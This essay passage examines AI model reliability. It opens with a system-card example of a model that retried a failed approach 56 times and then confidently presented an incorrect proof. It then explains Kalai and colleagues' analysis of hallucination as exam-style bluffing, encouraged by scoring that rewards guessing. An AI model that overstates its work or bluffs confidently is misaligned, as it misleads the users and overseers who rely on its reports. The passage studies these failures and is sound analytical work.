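The assessment suggests two things that researchers could test: that the model will hide distress about failure in order to keep performing, and that it will judge its own work accurately even when it faces internal conflicts. One example in the system card fits the second prediction badly. When asked to prove something unprovable, the model tried the same inadequate approach 56 times and then confidently presented an incorrect proof. Researchers would need results from many such tasks to refute the prediction. Anthropic calls the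 assessment exploratory and warns that its implications for real use are hard to predict.

### False statements

Language models also produce confident falsehoods, which most people call hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the word in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, but note that the error is fundamentally different from a human perceptual experience. "Confabulation" doesn't imply perception, but it excludes deliberate bluffing, and Kalai and colleagues compare the model to a student who bluffs in an exam.

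They find one cause in pretraining. Suppose we use a base model to sort an equal mixture of true and false statements, by checking whether it gives each one a high enough probability. They prove that

rate of false output ≥ 2 × rate of sorting errors − |V|/|E| − δ

V is the set of valid statements, E is the set of plausible errors, and δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities are calibrated. The last two terms are often small. A birthday, for example, has 364 wrong dates for every right one, and δ is small because pretraining tends to produce good calibration. A model that would misclassify 10% of the statements should therefore write falsehoods about 20% of the time or more.

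Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. This is a failure of imitation, because the model has learned the form of a statement about a birthday without learning the date.

Rewards can then keep the habit going. Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can therefore only help. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, while the tenth gave partial credit. They recommend penalising mistakes by t/(1 − t) points and telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above t. A model with a probability p of being right then expects

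p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. (They give the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but their formula makes it 3.)

The same scoring would matter in reward training. Suppose a model attempts a question eight times and the training method compares each score with the average of all eight, as described in the section on addiction. The model guesses four times, getting one right, and answers "I don't know" the other four times.

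| Response | Number | Score, ordinary test | Error, ordinary test | Score, penalty of 3 | Error, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct guess | 1 | 1 | +0.875 | 1 | +2 |
| Wrong guess | 3 | 0 | −0.125 | −3 | −2 |
| "I don't know" | 4 | 0 | −0.125 | 0 | +1 |

Under ordinary scoring, the errors add up to +0.5 for the four guesses and −0.5 for the four admissions of ignorance, so training encourages guessing. With the penalty, the totals are −4 and +4, so training encourages admitting ignorance.

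Kalai and colleagues support their argument with proofs and a survey of tests. Researchers could confirm it by training two copies of a model, scoring mistakes differently for each, and counting the falsehoods each produces. The argument comes from statistics and exam design, and psychiatry supplied only the disputed term "hallucination".

The clinical distinction behind that dispute could still be useful. Other research has found signals inside language models that help predict whether an answer is correct. If such a signal is present when a model states a falsehood, the model is closer to a bluffing student, and penalties for mistakes should help because training can tie the model's caution to the signal. If there is no signal, the error is closer to confabulation. Penalties could then make the model more cautious overall, but they couldn't teach it which answers to withhold, so it would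 need to look facts up instead.
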